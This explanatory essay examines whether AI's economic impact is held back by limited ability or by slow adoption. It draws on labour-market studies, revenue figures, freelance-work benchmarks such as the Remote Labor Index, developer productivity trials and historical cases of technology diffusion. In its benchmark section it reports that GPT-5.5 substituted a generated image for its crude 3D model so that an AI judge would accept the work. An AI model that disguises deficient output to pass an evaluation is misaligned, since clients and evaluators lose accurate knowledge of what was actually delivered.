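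The researchers warned that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the shortfall. Its size also depends on the assumption that fifteen years of growth would otherwise have continued. The researchers also found some evidence that points more specifically to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but virtually unchanged in the broader economy. Advertisements are an imperfect guide to hiring, partly because AI makes it easier for employers to post jobs they have little intention of filling.

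If AI caused the entire shortfall, and the missing workers would have earned an illustrative salary of $80,000, their combined pay would have been $120 billion a year. That is about 1.5% of the roughly $8 trillion a year that US employers pay for work that people can do from home. The loss would be serious for those workers, but it would be a very small part of automating all remote work.

Employers' statements are a poor guide to how many people AI has replaced. A company that hired too many people in 2021 may blame AI when it lays people off, because that sounds better to investors than admitting a mistake. A company that uses AI instead of hiring beginners doesn't have to announce it. Counts of layoffs attributed to AI can therefore overstate the layoffs AI caused and still miss most of its effect on employment.

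Surveys suggest that companies expect to replace more people than they do. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two rounds of a McKinsey survey. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next, 14% said that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California unemployment insurance claims that graduates in jobs exposed to AI have been losing them more often.

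### Pay

Falling demand for workers could in principle show up in wages before it shows up in employment, but AI's effect on pay is also uncertain while people still do part of the job. If AI took over bookkeepers' form-filling and left them the difficult cases, fewer people would be qualified for the job and its pay could rise. If AI handled the difficult cases instead, almost anyone could do the remaining work and pay could fall.

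In the ADP records, base pay has hardly diverged between more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew somewhat more slowly in more exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. The records exclude bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs. Employers are also often reluctant to cut salaries, so they may hire fewer people first.

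*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 by how much people used Claude for the work. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the most exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. They concluded that firms were keeping AI's benefits by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

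The details make AI an unlikely explanation for most of this. The decline was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, while top earners showed no significant effect. One would expect AI to affect well-paid office workers at least as much. Low-paid workers had received unusually large raises during the staff shortage after the pandemic, and the end of that shortage could have produced the same result. Even taken at face value, the loss is small. Edlich and Slok put it at $28 billion a year, less than 0.2% of all US pay, spread across 5.8 million workers at about $4,800 each.

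Hourly wages across the economy also fell behind prices, rising 3% in the year to November while inflation was 3.7%, according to Rainey. This average is weak evidence about automation because it includes jobs that AI hardly affects.

### The labour share

Full automation would push the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, towards zero, because that income would go to the owners of machines instead. The share is now about 60% in the United States. Erdil extrapolated it to get a timeline of a century or longer. He did not show his calculation, but the share would have to fall by an average of 0.6 percentage points a year to reach zero in a century.

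Spending on AI is still too small to have changed the labour share much. If Americans account for half of the world's spending on AI, they pay about $100 billion a year for it, or about 0.3% of GDP. If all of that money came out of wages, the labour share would be 0.3 percentage points lower. If firms cut wages by three dollars for every dollar they spent on AI and kept the difference as profit, the labour share would be one point lower, and recessions and recoveries can easily move it that much.

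It might also change little until automation is far advanced. Suppose that owners of land, buildings and other equipment always receive 40% of income, and that people and AI divide the remaining 60%. If AI takes over a fraction *a* of the work (measured by what employers pay for it today) and costs a fraction *r* of a human wage, then

labour share = 60% × (1 − a) ÷ (1 − a + a × r^(1 − σ)).

The table again uses an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5.

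| Work that AI does | Labour share if AI costs a tenth of a wage | Labour share if AI costs a hundredth of a wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 58% | 59% |
| 50% | 46% | 55% |
| 90% | 16% | 32% |
| 99% | 2% | 6% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

The cheaper AI is, the later labour's share of income falls, because employers spend little on the tasks AI does and most of the money still goes to the people who do everything else. If AI costs a hundredth of a wage, the labour share falls by only five percentage points while AI takes over the first half of the work, and more than half of the total decline comes with the last tenth. Extrapolating the early decline in a straight line would therefore greatly overestimate the time left until full automation.

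The result reverses if buyers readily switch from human work to whatever AI does cheaply. With a σ of 2, AI that costs a tenth of a wage would cut the labour share to 28% after taking over only a tenth of the work. Forecasters who expect such easy switching, as Barnett does for remote and in-person work, should therefore expect the labour share to fall early and treat a steady share as strong evidence that AI still does very little.

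## Can AI complete real paid work when adoption is not an obstacle?

Revenue, productivity and employment all depend on both what AI can do and how widely firms use it. Researchers can test ability directly by giving an AI system the instructions and files from a job that a client once paid for, then judging the result as the client would. No firm has to retrain staff or approve a contract first. If AI fails, its low revenue reflects low ability, but if it passes and revenue stays low for long, slow adoption must explain more of the shortfall.

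Failure at a task is more informative than success. An AI that cannot draw a usable floor plan from complete instructions will not replace an architect, but one that can draw the plan might still be unable to deal with the client or the planning office.

### The Remote Labor Index

The broadest test of this kind, *Remote Labor Index* (2025), uses freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and excluded 21 that did not suit a standard test. They bought 550 past projects from 358 experienced freelancers in the remaining categories, at an average of $41 per project. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from other sources, they had 240.

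The projects cover product design, architecture, animation, video games, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000, which raises the averages to 28.9 hours and $633, or about $22 an hour.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and works alone. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether to accept it. They accept work that is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would take as the finished job. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted.

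The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time in the first round, but that is weak evidence that they were reliable, because judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked every success, which is more reassuring.

AI cannot yet replace these human judges. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that an AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom because its actual 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D model in design software to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at using such software.

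The best agent completed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, about twice as many as other recent models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Agent or model | Results published | Projects accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First half of 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
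| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

Some of the rise came from a better test setup rather than better models. For the July results, the testers gave each model up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Customers could use the same setup, so the improvement is real.

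Revenue grew at roughly the same pace as the best score on the index until the score's latest jump. Anthropic and OpenAI together earned 5.5 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while the best score rose 6.3-fold between October 2025 and July 2026. Fable 5.2 brought that rise to 16.5-fold by November, too late to affect third-quarter revenue.

The comparison is rough, because a percentage that starts near zero can multiply quickly, and this one can now rise only another 2.4-fold before it reaches 100%. The two companies also sell a lot of programming help, much of which the index leaves out. Still, the 2025 result supports the economic-impact argument as it stood then, because an agent that could finish only one freelance project in forty would not have earned trillions even if customers had been eager to use it.

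### What agents still get wrong

In 2025, the judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and some houses looked different from one picture to the next. Agents did best at editing audio, generating images, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

Many of the failures occurred because the agents could not check their own work. This mattered most where checking means looking at an object from several sides, listening to a recording or playing a game. It also explains why adding an AI critic helped. By July 2026 the errors were subtler. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked good at first glance, but the prongs holding the stone were carelessly done. Fable 5.2 has presumably overcome some of these problems, since it completes more than twice as many projects.

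In July, success rates were flat or slightly higher for projects that had taken people longer, even though each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Agents finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which skilled people do quickly. A job's length is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do it, at least for jobs of up to a few weeks. The index provides almost no evidence about work that takes a year.

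Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They excluded local photography because it requires physical presence, and search-engine marketing because the results take time to appear. The brief never changes, so agents are not tested on revising their work when a client sees the first draft and wants something else. Each project starts afresh, so the index does not test learning on the job, which Patel considers essential to making employees useful. Nobody is responsible for the result either, so a judge loses nothing if an accepted floor plan turns out to be wrong, whereas an architect could be sued.

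### Near-expert scores on a narrower test

AI looks much more capable in some tests. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals averaging 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks for AI. The tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Patwardhan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, found that the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work.

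GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts soon afterwards (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026), but it completed only 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index.

Task length explains little of this difference, because a GDPval task takes an expert seven hours on average, not much less than the median freelance project. The kind of work matters more. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GDPval consists largely of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, while the index has far more design, video and 3D work. Epoch AI also argues that benchmarks favour clean, self-contained tasks because these are easier to grade. Such tasks leave out the work of finding out what the client wants, and they end before the client can change their mind or act on a mistake.

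The explanation for AI's missing trillions in revenue could depend on which test people used. In early 2026, someone relying on GDPval would have concluded that AI could already do much of the work in these occupations and blamed slow adoption, while someone relying on the Remote Labor Index would have blamed lack of ability. The index was the better guide to whole jobs, because employers also pay for the parts that GDPval leaves out.

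### Trials with software developers

AI can also be useful without finishing a job alone. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps people, run at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose for each task whether the developer could use AI.

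The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed the cut had been 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI. They used models from early 2025, so the slowdown result is now out of date. Their mistake about their own speed is still a reason to be careful with any survey that asks people how much time AI saves them.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI cut working time by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both margins of error included a 9% slowdown.

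These figures are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction. Some developers ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. Developers' reluctance to work without AI suggests that it had become more useful, but the first trial showed that their impressions of its usefulness can be badly wrong.

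METR avoided some of these problems by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed almost four times as many projects as Opus 4.6. The two tests differ in many ways, but a model's ability to work alone can evidently improve much more than the speed of people working with it.

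AI can also speed up work without adding much value, as when a developer uses it to quickly write ten small programs that nobody needs. In a May survey, METR (2026) therefore asked users about speed and value separately, defining value as what the users, their team or their managers would find valuable.

All this evidence comes from programming, where AI has advanced especially fast. The developers also chose what to ask for and judged the results, so even a large speed-up would not show that AI could do the job without them.

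### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over three tasks from his own workplace. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt, and all three failed:

- Claude Code built a working web interface for a complicated economic model, but many of its forecasts differed widely from those of the original.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, he would still rather have started again from scratch.
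- ChatGPT's browser agent copied the text of a finished article to Epoch AI's newsletter, but made up the footnotes.

The last task is tedious office work that takes Ho about two hours. He gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of completing each task by the end of 2026, and expected that chance to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029.

Epoch AI has since turned the exercise into a regular test, in which agents have to find information and use tools much as its employees do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. This does not mean they finished 65% of the tasks, because a research report with good charts and a wrong conclusion might earn most of the marks and still be unpublishable.

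*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested these two newer models and four others. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though Fable 5.2 had more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects.

Epoch AI is one small research organisation with demanding editors, and a company that wants routine reports might be satisfied sooner. But its test is easier than an employee's job in some ways, because someone else picks the tasks and Epoch AI's reputation does not depend on the agent's answers. Ho expects his job to change as AI takes over parts of it. For example, if AI became better than his colleagues at preparing questions for a podcast, they would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the conversation. A list of today's tasks can therefore make a job look closer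 to automation than it is.

### From a success rate to a share of the economy

Fable 5.2's 41.3% does not mean that AI can take over 41.3% of remote work. One reason is that somebody has to find out which results are good. Suppose the bookkeeping firm uses an agent that gets 41% of tax returns right, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. A bookkeeper needs two hours to prepare a return and, say, half an hour to check one. If the bookkeepers redo every failed return from scratch, the share of their time that the firm saves is

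saving = success rate − (checking time ÷ preparation time),

or 41% − 25% = 16%. With Fable 5's success rate of 16%, the firm would lose time by using the agent at all. The index's judges needed only 11 minutes per project on average, but they had a professional's finished version to compare with.

The firm could do better than this by giving the agent only simple returns, or by correcting its mistakes instead of starting again. So a low success rate can understate how useful AI is, as it does for developers who use AI as an assistant.

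The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on computing for each project. If it had always spent that much, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. At a success rate of 41.3%, the cost would be $363 per accepted project, still more than the freelancers' median price of $200.

AI may also succeed mainly at cheaper projects. The 2.5% of projects that Manus completed in 2025 accounted for only 1.2% of the total price. And freelance projects are an unusual sample of paid work, because the client has already decided what to order and written it down. Most remote workers are employees, who spend part of their time working out what needs doing. The index also excludes jobs that people cannot do from home, which account for more than half of US wages.

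These corrections change how much revenue to expect. If AI could do 41% of the world's remote work and sellers collected a tenth of the wages, they would earn about $830 billion a year, more than four times what customers now pay. With the 16% saving from the bookkeeping example, they would earn about $330 billion. Much of the apparent gap between ability and revenue may therefore be explained without adoption lag. Some lag is certain, though, because firms have had less than a month to use Fable 5.2.

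Other steps in the work can also keep output from rising as much as AI's success at single tasks suggests. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries, and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers produced more code, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. When programmers used AI agents, colleagues took longer to review each change, made more comments and sent more of the code back for revision. These firms had already adopted AI, so slow adoption cannot explain why output lagged.

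Freelancing should be among the quickest fields to adopt AI, because a client can give the next brief to an AI without reorganising anything. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. But clients may be paying people more for help with AI and less for the logos and sound effects that AI can now produce alone.

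## Would AI able to replace workers spread slowly?

Most employers can't switch to AI as easily as someone who hires freelancers, because their staff share files, computer systems and responsibilities that would have to be reorganized first. On the adoption-lag view, this could take years even if AI were able to do the work. Its proponents usually point to how slowly earlier inventions spread.

### Electric motors in factories

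In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He argued that electricity had looked just as disappointing at a similar stage. In 1900, about twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, which quoted the article.

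The motors' share rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003). Total factor productivity in US manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains why the first motors changed so little. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceilings. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to them. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Many owners simply replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the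 basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms.

The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then place the machines on a single floor, in the order that materials passed through them. The buildings could be lighter because the walls no longer supported heavy shafts, and workers could rearrange one department without stopping the others. But this worked best in a new factory, and owners did not want to scrap old ones that still ran well. David and Wright consider this the main reason electric power spread slowly before the 1920s.

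Steam power and computers also took time to raise productivity, according to the IMF's magazine (2025). Research it cites found that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first too small to affect national productivity much. Computers required firms to reorganise their administration. US productivity growth did pick up in 1995, eight years after Solow's remark.

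A bookkeeping firm that gives everyone a chatbot and changes nothing else is like the mill with motors in its basement. If the analogy holds, most of the benefit will come after firms redesign themselves around AI, and today's revenue is weak evidence of what AI could do in a firm built for it.

But part of electricity's delay was due to the motors themselves. Before 1885, the usual direct-current motor produced less than one horsepower. Devine notes that in the early 1890s steam was still cheaper for factories that needed a lot of power, and electricity prices fell substantially only after about 1914. Many owners were therefore right to keep their steam engines. The 1920s boom had other causes too. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which led employers to look for more reliable staff and keep them longer.

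Offices are also easier to change than factories. A bookkeeping firm can replace its software without remodeling its office or moving to a new building. And an AI that could do all remote work could plan its own introduction, which an electric motor could not do.

### What takes the time

Firms have to give AI access to private data and to the programs their staff use. In Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the head of Anthropic said that when a large company buys a coding agent, lawyers, security staff and compliance staff have to approve it, and someone has to set up accounts and change permissions. Old software that checks new code may need rewriting. The AI can do this, but a person has to notice the problem and ask.

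Someone also has to know what the AI should do. Will Larson, who wrote about introducing AI at the company Imprint, thinks this takes knowledge of the problem, experience with AI tools and ordinary IT work. He writes that one or two people at a young company may cover all three, while a large company needs three departments to cooperate (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Staff then have to check the results. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, summarises an economics paper whose authors expect checking to become the main human job once machines do most other tasks. How long a firm needs to keep checking depends on how often the AI makes mistakes and how much they cost. A firm should check every piece of work as long as

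error rate × cost of an error > cost of a check.

At the bookkeeping firm, an hour of work costs $30, so a half-hour check of a tax return costs $15. If an error that reaches a client costs $1,500, and checks catch every error, the firm should check all returns until fewer than 1% contain errors. The firm can be fairly confident of that after about 300 returns in a row without an error, because an AI with a 1% error rate would have such a run only about 5% of the time. Checking 300 returns takes 150 hours, or about a month for one bookkeeper.

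Trust can therefore grow quickly for common tasks, but it takes far longer where mistakes are rare and disastrous. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 cases, a firm would need about 300,000 cases without a failure. It would also have to repeat at least some of the test whenever it switched to a new model.

Liability delays adoption even when the AI is reliable. If a human bookkeeper makes a serious mistake, everyone knows who was responsible, and the firm can discipline that person. Fortune (2025) reports that AI projects often stall because nobody has settled who is accountable, so individual employees must decide whether to trust the output and may take the blame if it is wrong. This gives them a good reason to do the work the old way.

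Regulation can delay a useful technology for decades. In the United States, air traffic controllers still work with equipment from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks are obvious. Medicine, law and teaching have licensing rules that assume a person does the work, and only legislators or professional bodies can change them.

Finally, firms have to retrain people and reorganise their work, which is the investment behind the productivity J-curve. AI companies have begun to help with this. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and to farmers, to fit its models into their work.

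### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the adoption-lag view most fully in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They divide a technology's progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates the first three with language models, code editors that use them, and people who build simple apps with those editors. Each stage has its own speed limit, and he expects the full effects to take decades.

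Their central claim is that better AI will not remove the limits on the later stages, because those limits lie outside the AI. They wrote that neither disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the month before, nor any breakthrough that might come the next day should change anyone's view of their thesis.

Someone who expects full automation soon can instead argue from the same lags that low revenue is no reason to doubt that AI is nearly able to do everything. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that revenue is a poor guide to what AI can do, but they conclude that it is also hard to predict from AI's abilities when the economy will change. They doubt that AI researchers are close to building systems that improve themselves, though they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone succeeds.

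Supporters of the "near" view often expect highly capable AI to overcome the obstacles to its own adoption, which makes this argument harder for them to use. If they are right, the obstacles can explain AI's low revenue only if today's AI still lacks some important ability. The forecaster then needs another reason to think AI will gain that ability soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while something else slows the rest. In law, both sides of a dispute may use AI to produce more documents without benefiting society. This could explain weak productivity growth, but it does little to explain low AI revenue, since both law firms would still pay for the AI.

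Critics object that AI is spreading unusually fast. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, notes that people took up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered that giving people access to a product is different from getting them to use it well. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

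### Having AI, using it and handing over a job

About a quarter of US firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. Adoption has apparently slightly exceeded what firms expected.

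Older Census figures are much lower, mostly because the survey asked a narrower question: whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. The share that did rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag at the Economic Innovation Group. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains. A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could now count as a user, and the share jumped to about 18%.

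The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives implies a far higher figure, with 78% of the labour force working at firms that have adopted AI, according to TechInformed. This is partly because it counts workers rather than firms. Large firms adopt AI more often, and the 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees provide 56% of jobs. But when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights firms by their number of employees, its figure rises only from 18% to 32%. The rest of the difference must come from the questions and who answers them.

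The next table combines the Atlanta Fed's figure with Gallup's August 2026 figures for employees and an estimate of working hours that TechInformed attributes to economists at the St. Louis Fed.

| Measure of AI use in the United States | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Labour force at firms that have adopted AI | 78% |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Employees who use it at least a few times a week | 32% |
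| Employees who use it daily | 16% |
| Working hours spent using AI, early 2026 | 5.2% |

If the bookkeeping firm buys a licence for everyone, all ten bookkeepers count as working at a firm that has adopted AI. A bookkeeper who asks it two or three questions a week counts as a frequent user. None of these surveys measures whether the firm has handed a whole job over to AI. The shortfall in white-collar jobs is small, which suggests that firms rarely do so.

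AI use at work is growing, but more slowly than AI revenue. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp) reports that in August 2025, 10% of American employees used AI daily and 23% used it at least a few times a week. Daily use became 1.6 times as common in a year, while customers' spending on AI more than tripled. The comparison is rough because the usage figures cover only American employees, while the spending is worldwide. But it suggests that spending per daily user about doubled, so customers who already had AI probably account for much of the recent growth in revenue.

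In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations with AI told Gallup that it had made them more productive, and 17% called the effect extremely positive. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that the gains appear mainly in single tasks, with less effect on how whole workplaces run. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

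We would expect that flat share if firms were slow to reorganise, but also if AI could not do much of their work. Even a useful technology may not raise profits if competition forces every firm to pass its savings on to customers. So the McKinsey result is weak evidence either way.

### Would an AI worker be easier to take on than a person?

In his December 2025 essay, Patel called the slow-adoption explanation "cope", an excuse for what the models cannot do. He argued that employers already hire general-purpose workers all the time, even though a new bookkeeper knows nothing about the firm's clients, takes months to train, and often can't be judged in advance. An AI with the same abilities could read all the firm's messages and files in minutes and draw on what other copies had learned. Once one copy had done the job well, the firm could run ten more without any of the risks of hiring.

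He borrowed part of the argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who compares advanced AI to a skilled and enterprising immigrant rather than to a new kind of machine. Such people find work quickly in a new country without anyone redesigning the economy for them first. If AI could do what they do, it should spread at least as easily.

Patel thinks the most important ability AI still lacks is learning on the job. He described a dinner where a biologist said her recent work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a certain kind of immune cell or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thought this missed the point, because a typical working day contains a hundred such small judgements. Nobody would pay to build a training process for one laboratory's slides and then another for each of the other judgements, whereas a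 person learns each one from a colleague's remark and remembers it.

If he is right, much of what firms spend on adopting AI goes toward making up for its weaknesses. Employees write detailed instructions because the AI does not remember last week's corrections, or build a special connection to the accounting program because the AI can't reliably use the program as a bookkeeper would. Better AI would make this work unnecessary, but a survey of managers would count it as slow adoption.

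The comparison with hiring has weak points. An AI can't hold a licence or take legal responsibility, as an employee can. A new employee usually joins a functioning team, but replacing all ten bookkeepers would remove the people who know which clients forget their receipts. Those bookkeepers would also have little reason to help with the handover. And AI is quick to train because it can read every file at once, but a security department may refuse to give it that access.

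Copies of a model also share its faults. If one of ten human bookkeepers misunderstands a new tax rule, the other nine may notice, whereas ten copies of one model may all make the same mistake. A firm that has checked one copy has checked them all, as Patel says, but any error it missed will appear in every copy.

When Patel put his argument to Amodei, Amodei replied that the delays were real. A programmer at a large company can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as easily as one at a start-up, but start-ups adopt it many months earlier because large companies have more people who must approve it. Amodei has a commercial reason to blame customers for delays. But he also concedes something to Patel, since he expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology.

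### Programmers and everyone else

Adoption has been fastest in software. Kemp reported that 76% of employees in technology or information systems used AI at work in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 45% of all employees. The information sector also has the highest share of firms using AI, at 39.7%, followed by finance and insurance at 33.9%, according to Your AI Reference's (2026) summary of Census data.

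Both sides can explain this. AI is unusually good at programming, so Patel would expect programmers to use it most. But programmers also face few obstacles to adopting it. They can install a tool themselves, their work consists of text files, and automatic tests catch many mistakes. Comparing programmers with, say, lawyers therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Amodei's comparison is more useful because the AI is the same and only the kind of customer differs. It suggests that large companies' approval procedures add months rather than decades, at least for coding tools.

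Revenue growth makes it implausible that adoption lags far behind ability in all kinds of work. Spending on AI has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose this continues and adoption always trails ability by L years. Today's AI could then earn 3.3^L times as much as it does now if everyone adopted it at once.

| Adoption lag | How much more today's AI could earn |
| --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.8 times |
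| 1 year | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 11 times |
| 4 years | about 120 times |

Customers currently spend nearly $200 billion a year on AI. If spending lags capability by two years, existing AI could already be worth $2 trillion a year, the threshold if sellers collect a tenth of the wages they replace. For existing AI to be worth $20 trillion, the lag would have to be nearly four years. But customers are now paying for coding agents that became widespread only about a year ago, whereas a four-year lag would have them paying for models from around the release of ChatGPT. Long lags are possible in other kinds of work, so direct tests matter more there, and in those tests the newest models still fall short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

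Results on paid freelance projects imply a lag similar to Amodei's. They suggest that if sellers collected a tenth of the wages, AI could now bring in 1.7 to 4 times what customers pay for it, which corresponds to a lag of five months to a little over a year.

### New firms

A new firm has no old procedures to change and no staff to retrain. If AI can do a job and existing firms are merely slow to adopt it, new firms should be able to take their customers.

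Suppose two bookkeepers leave to start their own firm, and AI can do all the work of their eight former colleagues for $60,000 a year in computing. The old firm spends $600,000 a year on wages and $200,000 on equipment. The new one spends $120,000 on its founders' wages, $60,000 on AI and at most $200,000 on equipment. It can therefore handle the old firm's 10,000 returns for less than half the cost, and it can cut its fees until the old firm's clients leave. AI revenue would rise even if the old firm never adopted AI.

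In early 2026, the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that slow institutions will prevent AI from displacing workers quickly. Offsetting Behaviour's blog post on this argument, *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), raises the possibility that AI could spread through new firms replacing old ones. Slow adoption inside existing firms would then delay displacement only as long as new firms faced delays of their own.

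So far there is little evidence that new firms run almost entirely by AI are taking over whole industries. The best start-ups are reaching $100 million in revenue faster than ever, according to Sequoia Capital, which invests in start-ups and so has an interest in the claim. But a start-up can grow this fast by selling tools to existing firms, as the coding app Cursor does. Such growth is evidence of strong demand for AI tools, but it doesn't show whether an AI-run firm could win clients from accountants or architects.

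Census data point weakly in the other direction. Your AI Reference reports that AI use among firms with fewer than 20 workers did not change meaningfully between December 2025 and May 2026. But most small firms are restaurants, shops and other businesses with no plan to replace anyone with AI, so a few thousand new AI-run firms would hardly affect the average. Counting newly founded firms and recording their revenue and number of employees would be a much better test.

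New firms do face some lags, because they need customers who trust them, insurers who will cover them and, in some professions, licensed staff. These barriers are low in translation, illustration and market research. If AI could do the whole job in one of those fields and new firms still had not taken much of the market after two or three years, the adoption-lag view would have much more support than it does now. If new firms grow quickly only once AI passes realistic tests of the work, Patel's explanation fits better.

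### Which delays would shrink?

Better AI would remove some causes of delay almost entirely and leave others as they are.

| Cause of delay | Effect of better AI |
| --- | --- |
| Connecting AI to data and software | Shrinks a lot if AI can use ordinary programs, though someone must still grant access |
| Teaching it how the firm works | Mostly disappears if AI can learn on the job |
| Checking its work | Shrinks quickly for common tasks, slowly where rare errors are disastrous |
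| Retraining staff | Shrinks as AI needs less supervision |
| Reorganising the firm | Shrinks somewhat, because AI can do much of the planning but managers must agree to it |
| Settling who is liable | Changes little until courts, insurers or legislators act |
| Licences and regulation | Change only when governments or professional bodies decide |

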